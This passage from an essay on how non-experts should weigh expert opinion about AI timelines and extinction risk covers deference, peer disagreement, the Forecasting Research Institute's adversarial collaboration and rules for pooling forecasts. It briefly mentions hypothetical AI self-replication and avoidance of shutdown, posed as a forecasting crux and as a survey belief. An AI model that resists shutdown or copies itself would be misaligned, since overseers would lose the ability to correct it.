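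Lackey recommends treating experts as advisers, who give reasons and answer questions. She thinks everyone should use experts as jurors do, by listening to expert witnesses from both sides and then weighing what they heard. In one of her examples, an oncologist called Matilda tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying on a competent colleague who had no time to explain the test results to her. Matilda may well *know* that the patient has cancer, but Lackey thinks she shouldn't assert it as his doctor, because she couldn't answer his questions. Someone who announces that AGI will arrive in 2032 because a well-informed friend said so is in much the same position.

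### What if the expert says something absurd?

Zagzebski imagines a physician who tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life. You trust your belief that this would be a mistake more than your judgement that she is a good guide to your health, so you stop treating her as an authority. Zagzebski concludes that absurd advice is not an objection to preemption, because preemption applies only while you think the physician is a better guide than you are.

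Lackey thinks this reply abandons preemption. To notice that 4,000 pills is absurd, the patient has to compare the advice with his own medical knowledge, which preemption was supposed to exclude. Someone who weighs evidence would also follow the expert unless he had strong evidence against her. Lackey adds that many people don't find their authorities' outrageous claims outrageous. If a pastor teaches that women are morally inferior to men, and everyone in his congregation already trusts him on such matters, preemption would make it rational for them to believe him.

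The total-evidence view handles the physician case more easily. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and then hears an expert assert it. If the expert is 100 times as likely to assert the claim when it is true as when it is false, the reader should raise its probability to about 1 in 10,000, and should suspect that the expert is joking or unwell. If she treats the expert as an adviser, she can also ask him what he meant.

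A weakness of weighing is that laypeople may be poor judges of what is absurd. Most people have enough experience of medicine to reject advice to take 4,000 pills an hour, but nobody has comparable experience of advanced AI. In 2022, superforecasters thought AI was very unlikely to win gold at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025, but it did. A reader who dismissed every forecast that sounded ridiculous would have dismissed some of the better ones.

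### What if nobody's reliability is known?

To treat a forecaster as an authority on when AGI will arrive, a reader must judge that he is more likely to be right than she is. She can't check this against a record of correct AGI dates, because nobody has one. If she can't make the judgement, preemption doesn't apply and she is left with her own reasons. Lackey points out that if she recognizes two authorities who disagree, she can't weigh one against the other without giving up preemption.

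The total-evidence view applies to forecasters of unknown reliability, but their opinions should change the reader's view only slightly. She will end up close to her original view, which may have been poorly founded.

Lackey argues that the adviser model is especially helpful when a listener can't tell which of two experts is more reliable, because she can still tell which one explains the subject clearly and takes her concerns seriously. This is true, but a clear explanation can be wrong, and Levy's polished debaters would do well by this standard. A good adviser could teach a reader why AGI might arrive in 2030 and why it might take until 2060, and the reader might still have no idea which is more likely.

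### Lewis and Habryka on expert consensus

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis 2017) recommends deferring to groups of experts. Lewis argues that a person should give her own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally well-placed person. Her beliefs should match an idealized consensus of experts, which she estimates by giving more weight to reliable people and correcting for known biases. He compares a layperson's brain to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Someone who can read the clock learns practically nothing more about the time from the sundial.

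Lewis and Habryka (2018) debated whether non-experts should defer at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. One of their examples was a person who spends two hours on Google and concludes that Iraq has no chemical weapons. Lewis said that a stranger who hears this should give the conclusion almost no weight, because thousands of people have opinions on the question and some have studied it at length. The searcher should give it no more weight than the stranger does, since the search is equally good evidence whoever did it.

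Oliver Habryka, who worked on designing online discussion platforms, thought the answer depended on the methods people used. He would dismiss a stranger who claimed to have overturned a major result in mathematics, because mathematicians' methods have worked repeatedly. But he would give an amateur making a claim about Iraq perhaps a 20% or 30% chance of being right, because he had never heard of a large group of experts who reliably answered such questions correctly. He thought general reasoning skills often matter more than knowledge of a subject. One such skill is making simple numerical estimates, which he guessed 5–15% of people do regularly. He would therefore sometimes trust a friend over a professor if he had seen only the friend's reasoning.

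Lewis replied that he would gladly defer to people with a good record across many subjects, but he rarely saw evidence that the people Habryka's community trusted had one. In his essay, he asked anyone who wants to set the experts aside, "How are you better?" If a group of experts has a poor forecasting record, a critic with no record is at best their equal in that respect, and the experts probably still know more about the subject. Lewis's question is a good one for a reader who has learned that AI experts underestimated progress on benchmarks. Those errors are a reason to move the experts' dates earlier, but they don't show that the reader's own date is better.

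Both men wanted to defer to whoever is most accurate, so part of their disagreement is factual. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has since partly tested it. Superforecasters and specialists were nearly tied, which supports Habryka's belief in general skills, but specialists were better at forecasting AI benchmarks, which suggests that those skills did not fully make up for knowing the subject.

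Habryka's most awkward question for Lewis was who counts as an expert. Lewis acknowledged that most philosophers don't believe in God, while most philosophers of religion, at least in the United States, do. Perhaps the specialists know the arguments better, or perhaps believers are more likely to choose that subject. He admitted that people can pick their experts to get the answer they want. Similarly, a reader can get a higher estimate of AI risk by polling safety researchers, or a lower one by polling superforecasters.

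They did not discuss AI timelines, but their advice would differ in fairly clear ways. Suppose a reader's study of the trends leads her to expect AGI in 2032, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implies a date in the late 2050s. Lewis would have her start with the dates from the panel and other groups of forecasters, move them earlier to allow for past underestimates of AI progress, and hold the result with little confidence because the experts disagree. If she had an argument the experts might have missed, he would have her estimate how far it would change their forecasts, then publish it to test that estimate.

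Habryka would also start with the panel, but he would expect to change his mind as he learned which members had built an explicit model and which had a good record on AI. He might then trust two or three careful forecasters more than the panel's median. The reader could do better than the median this way, but only if she can recognize good methods, an ability Levy doubts novices have. Lewis's approach also requires judgement, because someone has to choose and weight the groups, but misjudging any one forecaster would do less damage.

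### Believing, saying and investigating

Habryka distinguished between giving a best guess when forced to answer and trying to understand a subject. He thought a mathematics student who protests that a strange axiom can't possibly be true is more likely to become a great mathematician than one who notes that experts accept it and moves on. Lewis agreed that people should learn as the first student does, as long as they give the modest answer when asked what is most probably true.

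The protesting student has an *independent impression*, meaning what she would believe on her own reading of the reasons, before adjusting for what others think. It can include arguments she learned from other people, if she finds them convincing, but not the fact that those people believe the conclusion. Her all-things-considered belief also takes that fact into account. Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* makes the same distinction in different words, and suggests saying something like a probability of 0.8 "by my lights", but 0.6 once I account for my peers. The forum entry *Independent impression* credits Claire Zabel with noticing that the two pairs of terms match.

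Suppose the reader's independent impression is a 60% chance of AGI by 2035, and she lowers her estimate to 30% after considering the experts' views. If she is deciding whether to put off saving for retirement, she should use the 30%. But if a friend is collecting opinions, the 60% is usually more helpful, because the friend may already have counted the experts. Ideally, she would give both numbers and say which is which.

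It is less clear whether people should defer to others when choosing what to investigate. A commenter on Michael Aird's *Independent impressions* (2021) argued that people may do better work when it follows from their own impression, because they find it more motivating. The commenter also advised against moving far towards other people's beliefs if their arguments are unpersuasive. It matters whether those people are unconcerned about a danger because of a good argument you haven't heard or because they have never thought about it. A researcher also has reason to depart from the consensus because a theory with a 10% chance of being right may be well worth studying if almost nobody else is studying it, even though she should bet against it.

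### How an information cascade starts

When people report only their all-things-considered beliefs, a large group can agree on the basis of very little evidence. Suppose several people start with even odds that AGI will arrive by 2035. Each has a private piece of evidence, or signal, that points to the right answer two times in three, independently of the others. They announce "yes" or "no" in turn.

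The first two people both say "yes", and each reveals their own signal by doing so. Each signal has a likelihood ratio of 2, so together they make the odds 4 to 1 in favour. The third person gets a "no" signal, which halves the odds to 2 to 1. She still thinks "yes" is more likely, so she says "yes", as she would have if her signal had agreed with theirs. Her announcement therefore carries no new information, which makes her a non-discriminating reflector in Goldman's sense. The fourth person and everyone after him are then in the same position as the third.

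Everyone behaves sensibly, but a thousand people saying "yes" provide no more evidence than the first two, and there is a 20% chance that they are all wrong. Suppose that two of the next eight people have "yes" signals and six have "no" signals. The ten signals together would then be four "yes" and six "no". Someone who could see them all would put the probability of AGI by 2035 at 20%, while someone who hears only the announcements would put it at 80%.

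If the third person had given her independent impression ("based on my own evidence, no"), the fourth could have used it. Precise probabilities would also work if everyone knew who had heard whom. The third person would say 67% if her own signal was contrary and 89% if it was supporting, so listeners could infer which signal she had. But in real conversations about AI, people rarely know where a speaker's number came from.

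### Whom do people defer to on AI timelines?

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke suspected that something similar was happening with AI timelines. He worried that people were treating one another's dates as independent when nearly all came from about ten people. This could make the community overconfident, and groups whose members mostly talk to each other might converge on a date for no good reason. People who never explain how they defer also have no occasion to check whether their method makes sense.

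Clarke therefore asked people to say whom they were deferring to, and how. One of his examples was a speaker who adopts the timelines of Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy because nobody else seems to have thought about the question as much. Another speaker might say that he spent half an hour putting his own numbers into Cotra's model, which compares AI with the brain, and got a median of 2030, but doesn't know whether he accepts all of the model's assumptions. Clarke also thought it fine to say that you have no view of your own and don't know whom to trust.

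A commenter on Clarke's post pointed out that some people use "defer" to mean adopting another person's probability, while others use it to mean treating that probability as evidence. If you are 90% confident in a claim and an expert is 70% confident, adopting her figure lowers your confidence, but treating her opinion as a further independent reason to believe the claim raises it.

Clarke also surveyed 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong in October 2022, asking whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. Respondents could name themselves. The two most common answers were themselves and Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, each about twice as common as anyone below these four. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed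 the order a little but not the overall picture.

This partly confirms Clarke's suspicion. Apart from the respondents themselves, a handful of people dominated the list, and the organizers grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views relied on similar assumptions or arguments. Some of the less popular people on the list may also have been deferring to the more popular ones. But many respondents said they relied on their own judgement, which we would not expect if everyone were copying.

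It is hard to know how independent those judgements were. Respondents had to decide for themselves how much study made their view independent rather than deferential, and some may have claimed independence because it sounds impressive. Anyone on the two forums could take part, so the sample may not represent even their users. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and the list of names would probably be different today.

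Another commenter on Clarke's post described the opposite fault, which he called *anti-deference*. When a sceptic such as Gary Marcus says that present methods can't produce AGI, people in AI safety who don't take him seriously may respond by expecting AGI even sooner. That would make sense only if he were more likely to be sceptical when AGI is near than when it is far away.

A comment on Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) comes close to what Clarke wanted. The commenter gave about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, and added that deferring to other experts didn't move these dates much later. Readers can therefore treat the numbers as roughly the commenter's independent view.

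### Deferring with an understanding of the reasons

In March 2026 a LessWrong contributor wrote that they had half-jokingly considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning their career around the result. The forecasters were all smarter than the contributor and had spent thousands more hours on the question, so trying to improve on their forecasts seemed pointless.

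The writer came to see simply deferring to others as a mistake, partly because it requires a judgement about whom to defer to. Choosing superforecasters gives weight to calibration, while choosing the heads of AI companies gives weight to inside information. A completely independent view is unrealistic, since hardly anyone will learn machine learning from scratch and build their own forecasting model. The writer recommended that non-experts defer only to people whose reasons they understand.

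The best argument for learning the reasons behind a forecast is that you can then judge when to revise it. Suppose two readers take 2034 from the same forecaster, and only one knows that the date depends on investment in computing power growing at its present rate. If investment then collapses, she can immediately switch to a later date, while the other has to wait for the forecaster to update. Lackey makes a related point about preemption, which is that someone who ignores all evidence except her authority's view for years will have very little to go on if she loses faith in that authority.

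Garfinkel gives an example of deference without reasons in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He thought Yudkowsky's pessimistic post "Death with Dignity" had a large effect on readers even though it contained few substantial arguments, and he couldn't imagine a similar post by anyone else having nearly as much effect. Readers who became more afraid because of it had no particular premise to check against later events.

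Understanding the reasons for a forecast does not by itself make the forecast more accurate. In the earlier example, the reader who always sided with the expert got 80 answers right whether or not she knew his reasons. She might even do worse after studying them, if they made her confident enough to overrule him when he was right. To avoid this, she could use what she learns to decide when a forecast is out of date, but be much slower to replace it with her own. She also needn't study every subject this closely. A few evenings' reading about AI is worthwhile for someone choosing a career in AI policy, but probably not for someone who was asked about it at dinner.

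## How should disagreement among experts be weighed?

A reader who defers to experts needs a rule for when those experts disagree. Philosophers usually start with the simpler case of two epistemic peers, people with equally good evidence and judgement, who disagree. Each has to decide how far to move towards the other's view.

### Two friends and a restaurant bill

The philosopher David Christensen imagines two friends in a restaurant who each work out each person's share of the bill in their heads. They do this often, and have been right equally often in the past. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should now be about equally confident in the two answers, since neither has a reason to favour an answer merely because it is their own.

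Adam Elga, who also defended this *equal-weight view* in 2007, stated it more precisely. Before working on a question, you estimate how likely you are to be right if you and the other person disagree. If you then do disagree, that estimate should be your confidence in your own answer. For peers it is 50%, but the rule also covers unequal pairs. The reader in the earlier example was right in 12 of her 44 disagreements with a more accurate expert, so she should be 27% confident in her own answer when they disagree.

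Elga argued that any rule other than giving a peer's judgment the same weight as one's own would let people conclude, without evidence, that they are better judges than their peers. Suppose a forecaster sides with himself in each of a hundred disagreements with a peer. If he may trust those verdicts, he can conclude that the other forecaster was usually wrong, and so was never his peer, without having checked any of the answers.

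Thomas Kelly objects that the equal-weight view ignores the evidence that the two peers disagree about. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of some event. One forecaster reads it correctly and says 20%, while her peer misreads it and says 80%. On the equal-weight view, both should move to about 50%, so his mistake counts for as much as her sound reasoning. If both had misread the evidence and said 80%, the view would have them stay at 80%. On Kelly's *total-evidence view*, what they should believe depends on the original evidence as well as on their opinions, so the forecaster who reasoned well may stay closer to 20%. Lackey similarly holds that an authority's opinion should be weighed together with the other evidence.

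Defenders of equal weight answer that someone who has misread the evidence usually feels as sure as someone who hasn't, so neither forecaster can tell whether she is the one entitled to keep her forecast. This dispute matters less to non-experts, who can't assess much of the original evidence. Kelly also accepts that the opinions of enough peers can outweigh that evidence. On both views, then, a non-expert should rely mainly on what the experts think and how reliable they are.

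### Are Hinton and LeCun peers?

Elga did not think his equal-weight view required everyone to split the difference in ethics or politics, because it requires that only of people who consider each other peers. Two people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many connected questions, such as whether people have souls. Each thinks the other is wrong about most of those questions, and so would not have expected the other to be right about abortion. They therefore don't consider each other peers on that subject.

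Hinton and Yann LeCun seem to be in this position. They shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, so their credentials are about equal. But LeCun also doubts that today's language models will lead to human-level AI and that an intelligent machine would want to dominate anyone. If they disagree on five such questions, and Hinton is 80% confident of his answer to each, he should expect LeCun to be right about only one of them. That gives him a reason to discount LeCun's view of extinction too. LeCun can reason the same way about Hinton.

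If experts judge each other's reliability partly by their views on connected questions, then, oddly, the more two experts disagree, the less weight each has to give the other's opinion. Christensen thinks they should judge each other's reliability on grounds that don't depend on the disputed reasoning. Elga answers that once they set aside every connected question, too little may remain to judge who is more reliable.

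A third party with no opinion on the five questions can't use them to give either man's view less weight. She could check how their predictions about language models have turned out, and whether each can state the other's case in terms the other would accept. These checks might show that one man understands AI better, but they would be weaker evidence about extinction, which also depends on questions outside their field. If she finds no difference, giving them equal weight is reasonable, but only because she doesn't know who is more reliable.

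She would also need to know what their figures mean. LeCun's is effectively zero. Sanders quoted Hinton's as 10–20%, but *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives it as about 50%, relying on a list compiled by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. Both figures could be accurate if 50% is Hinton's independent impression and 10–20% is his estimate after allowing for colleagues who worry less. Averaging the lower figure with LeCun's would then count opinions like LeCun's twice.

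Comparing only these two men also leaves out other experts. The two are famous partly for disagreeing, and most of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys gave estimates between theirs.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk work together to try to find out why. This was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Some critics of the Institute's earlier persuasion tournament had suspected that its participants never properly took in each other's arguments.

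The "skeptical" group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The "concerned" group consisted of eleven AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the Institute expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them. All 22 estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

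*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project involving people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it. The sceptics began by reading a series of essays by Karnofsky and other material that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Everyone argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with a member of the other group in which they summarized each other's views. Most sceptics also attended three question sessions with AI risk specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

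| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4%–55% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001%–2% |

The groups barely converged, and the debate accounted for little of the small change in their estimates. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned an argument of the kind the sceptics favoured, about how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

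Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. In a final survey, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the arguments the other group had given. Both groups reported, for example, that sceptics think many separate things would have to go wrong and that killing everyone is hard. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer than eight weeks.

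### Which events would change their minds?

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for *cruxes*, events whose outcome would change people's estimates of the risk, and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Nearly all concerned events before 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.

A good crux is an event that is reasonably likely and would greatly change a person's estimate of the risk. Suppose Alice thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20%, and sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happened, she would raise her estimate to 28%; if it didn't, she would lower it to 15.7%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would give her only about 2% of the information she would get from learning whether the catastrophe will happen.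 Even so, this question was about as informative as the ones that ranked highest for the concerned group.

The table gives median answers for some of the questions.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (concerned / sceptical) | Concerned group's risk if it does / doesn't | Sceptical group's risk if it does / doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that an AI can replicate itself and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
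| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI models must pass tests before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The question about replication was among those that would most reduce the disagreement between the two sides. If evaluators such as METR found these abilities, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, because sceptics gave more weight to demonstrations than to theory. If the evaluators found none by 2030, the concerned group would become slightly less worried. But for a typical pair of opponents, the answer should narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points.

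Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed questions that would make a larger difference. But the sceptics' low estimates also limited how much they could expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

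Both groups would learn a good deal from seeing the people they trust change their minds, and for the sceptics this was the most informative question. The Institute thinks the most likely reason is that participants expect those people to change their minds only if surprising evidence appears. That is reasonable, but it means that some of the 22 estimates partly depend on the opinions of the same few colleagues.

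An outsider can learn from questions that neither group considered a crux. The groups disagreed widely about whether AI models would have to pass tests before deployment. If such a rule exists by 2030, the result will favour the concerned group's policy forecast by a likelihood ratio of 8, and if it doesn't, the result will favour the sceptics' forecast by 4.5. Forecasting how governments respond to AI is part of estimating the risk of extinction, though the result won't show which group is right about that risk.

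### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The groups gave more similar answers about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population because of misaligned AI, and very low human well-being. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one would happen, and the median sceptic gave 30%.

Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The median concerned participant gave an 88% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then, and the median sceptic gave 90%. But they gave the Institute very different dates for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics seem to expect a long period in which very capable AI exists and people remain in charge.

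The thousand-year question changed both the period and the outcomes, so its results can't show how much of the agreement came from each, or whether the two groups disagree mostly about timing. Another question changed only the outcome, asking about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The medians were 32% and 1%, so a broader definition alone brought the groups closer but left a factor of 32 between them.

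### Pooling 20% and 0.12%

A reader who wants a single probability can combine, or *pool*, the two final medians. Their arithmetic mean is (20% + 0.12%)/2, or 10.1%. Another common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 0.25 to 1 for 20% and about 0.0012 to 1 for 0.12%. The square root of their product gives odds of about 0.0173 to 1, or a probability of 1.7%.

The two rules preserve different properties, and only the arithmetic mean preserves sums. Suppose the concerned group divides its 20% into 10% for misuse of AI and 10% for loss of control, while the sceptics divide their 0.12% into 0.11% and 0.01%. Taking the arithmetic mean of each part and adding the results still gives 10.1%. We could instead take the geometric mean of the groups' probabilities for misuse, loss of control and no catastrophe, and rescale the three to add up to 100%. Merely dividing up the catastrophe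 then lowers the total risk from 1.7% to 1.5%.

Pooling forecasts by the geometric mean of their odds gives the same result whether the groups update on shared evidence before or after pooling, a property statisticians call *external Bayesianity*. Suppose everyone learns of new evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. The concerned group should go from 20% to 71% and the sceptics from 0.12% to 1.2%. The geometric mean of the odds then gives 15% in either order. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives 36% if the groups update first and 53% if we pool first.

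The best rule depends on why the reader thinks the groups disagree. If she believes that one group has the right probability, and thinks each is equally likely to be right, she should use the arithmetic mean. If she thinks both groups are estimating the same quantity and tend to be wrong by some factor in either direction, the geometric mean makes more sense. A reader who holds the first belief but adopts 1.7% is acting as if the concerned group had only an 8% chance of being right, since 8% of 20% plus 92% of 0.12% is about 1.7%.

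The choice of mean could determine policy. If a government would accept a long pause only when the risk exceeds 5%, it should pause if it uses the arithmetic mean of the two estimates, but not if it uses the geometric mean. Other decisions depend less on the exact estimate. One sceptic thought that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

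The geometric rule is also very sensitive to the exact size of small estimates. Suppose Hinton's estimate is 15% and we try several values for LeCun's "effectively zero".

| LeCun's estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| 0.01% | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| 0.0001% | 7.5% | 0.04% |
| 0% | 7.5% | 0% |

If forecasts are pooled with a geometric mean, one person who enters 0% makes the pooled estimate 0%. This is a serious fault because the experiments on wording suggest that respondents may not distinguish between one in ten thousand and one in a million. The arithmetic mean has the opposite fault, because it is almost the same whether a sceptic has a mild doubt or an excellent argument.

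Neither result represents the view of experts in general, because the Institute chose the 22 participants for their disagreement, and a different selection would have given different medians. Even with the same participants, using each group's mean (23.8% and 0.46%) instead of its median raises the geometric result from 1.7% to 3.7%.

### When should agreement produce a more extreme estimate?

Both pooling rules give 20% if two experts each say 20%. That is right if they have the same evidence, but can be badly wrong if each has evidence that the other lacks.

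Suppose both experts started at 10%, and each moved to 20% after making a different discovery. Each discovery raised the odds from 1/9 to 1/4, a likelihood ratio of 2.25. Someone who knows both discoveries should multiply the original odds by 2.25 twice, which gives a probability of 36%, higher than either expert's estimate. But if the experts had started at 50% and moved to 20%, each discovery would have been evidence against the catastrophe, and together they would lower the probability to 6%.

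How experts' estimates should be combined depends on the probability they started from. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) considers two independent experts who estimate the risk of catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If neither expert admits to any ignorance, Dempster's rule, one of two popular methods he describes, combines their estimates into 4.2%, because, he explains, both are giving evidence that no catastrophe will occur. Their estimates are both evidence against catastrophe only if they began above 20%, and the formula in effect assumes they began at 50%. If they had begun at 1%, the same two estimates would combine into 81%.

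For the extinction debate, averaging is usually safer than multiplying. Participants in the adversarial collaboration had read much of the same material and knew of no past case of AI takeover, so most of their evidence was shared. Multiplying would be more appropriate if researchers at two AI companies each became more worried after seeing different unpublished results. Anyone combining such estimates should ask what each person's initial estimate was and what changed it.

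### Why doesn't more evidence close the gap?

The participants in the adversarial collaboration shared their evidence for two months and remained far apart. They differed more in their starting assumptions than in their evidence. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, as it was to large mammals on most continents.

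Shared evidence doesn't remove a difference in initial estimates if both sides interpret it in the same way. Suppose one person puts the risk at 25% and another at 0.1%, so their odds differ by a factor of 333. Evidence that is a hundred times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't would move them to 97% and 9%. Their odds would still differ by a factor of 333, and the gap in percentage points would be much larger. But they would now agree that the danger was serious enough to act on.

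Some disagreement also comes from differing definitions. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gave extremely bad outcomes a probability similar to the concerned group's, but thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely. That reader might answer 20% if "catastrophe" means any extremely bad outcome, or 4% if it means only extinction.

The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several logical steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help anyone forecast. That doubt is reasonable, but it is unlikely to explain an estimate as low as 0.12% on its own. Suppose a theoretical argument, if sound, implies a 30% risk. A sceptic who gives it only a 10% chance of being sound should still put the risk at 3% or more. To reach 0.12%, she would have to give it a 0.4% chance, or have positive reasons to think that humanity would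 survive. The sceptics did offer such reasons, including the difficulty of killing people in remote places and the likelihood that society would respond to early dangers.

### Field's survey of AI experts

Another possible explanation is that the sceptics don't know the literature. Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by asking AI experts what they believed and how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and fewer than a tenth were safety researchers.

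Respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. People with the "controllable tool" view tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. Those who saw AI as a tool also tended to want AGI sooner. The clusters reflect correlations between answers, so many respondents presumably held some of both views.

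Many respondents knew little about safety concepts. Some 63% knew at most the name of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AIs with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the concept well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract says that 21% "had heard of" it, which understates how many recognized the term.) Similarly, 58% knew at most the name of *scalable oversight*, which means ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than people.

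Respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well tended to be more concerned. Among them, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. But judging by the published percentages, that group had only about 20 people, so 15% would be three people. The averages for safety researchers are consistent with a group of only seven, none of whom can have agreed with the statement. If all seven were among the 20, then three of the other 13 agreed, or 23%. With a group that small, the gap between 23% and 41% could easily be due to chance.

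The correlations elsewhere in the survey were also modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

### Should unfamiliarity count against a sceptic?

A sceptic who has never heard an argument can't have found a flaw in it. If she would be equally sceptical whether the argument was good or bad, her scepticism isn't evidence about its quality. Her opinion may still be evidence on questions she knows about, such as whether current methods are likely to produce AGI.

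Not knowing a field's vocabulary is a weaker reason to discount someone's opinion. An astronomer may know none of astrology's technical terms, but that is no reason to trust astrologers about the planets. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. In Field's survey, 51% of respondents thought that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, and at least 14% of respondents thought so even though they had never heard the term "instrumental convergence" or knew it only by name.

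If ignorance of the arguments caused most scepticism, learning them should reduce it. Field gave respondents one of four short passages, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a magazine article that did not mention catastrophe, and found no clear effect on their beliefs. But five minutes' reading is a weak test. The adversarial collaboration was a much stronger one, and its sceptics still gave a median of 0.12% after about 80 hours. This shows that intelligent people can know the case for AI risk well and remain unconvinced. Most of these sceptics were superforecasters, however, so the result doesn't show how machine-learning researchers would respond. LeCun has argued about AI risk in public for years, so he can't be dismissed as uninformed either.

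Immersion in the literature can also make a believer's opinion weaker evidence. If spending years among people who fear AI would make someone fearful whether or not the danger was real, her fear is not evidence of danger. The concerned participants said they would cut their estimates sharply if respected alignment researchers changed their minds, which suggests that they rely on one another to some extent. In Field's survey, the most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with empirical machine learning, so each side had a gap in its knowledge.

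Applying only one of these discounts would be unfair. A reader who gives less weight to sceptics for not having read the arguments should also ask which counterarguments believers have read. The most informative opinions come from people who know both subjects and whose views changed as they learned the second. If most machine-learning researchers who study safety closely became worried, and few who were already worried stopped worrying, that would support the believers.

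### Broad timelines

When experts disagree about a date, the reader can average the probabilities they give to each year instead of choosing a single date. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI around 2030 and another around 2060, each give or take five years. Averaging their probabilities produces a distribution with two peaks, which represents the disagreement much better than the midpoint of 2045, a year that both consider unlikely.

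The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that most people should have *broad timelines* of this kind. Someone with a narrow forecast has to believe that equally informed people who disagree with her are very unlikely to see things more clearly than she does. Ord thinks that when peers disagree, the other person sees things more clearly about half the time. His argument is close to the equal-weight view, so it is less persuasive to anyone with good reason to consider the other forecasters less reliable.

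Individual forecasters are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Ord discusses the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting powerful AI soon. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance of this happening by then. His median was 2030, and his central 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, and his central 80% range ran from three years to about a century ahead.

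Ord uses a range this wide for planning when he considers whether to write a book. He assumes a book needs about five years to have an effect, and gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive before then. The project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have, so it may still be worth doing. If he used only the median, he would ignore the chance of finishing too late, and if he assumed AI would arrive in two years, he would never start. Similarly, a government with a broad timeline should prepare for early arrival and also fund research that will take a decade to pay off.

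### Can experts report ignorance instead of a probability?

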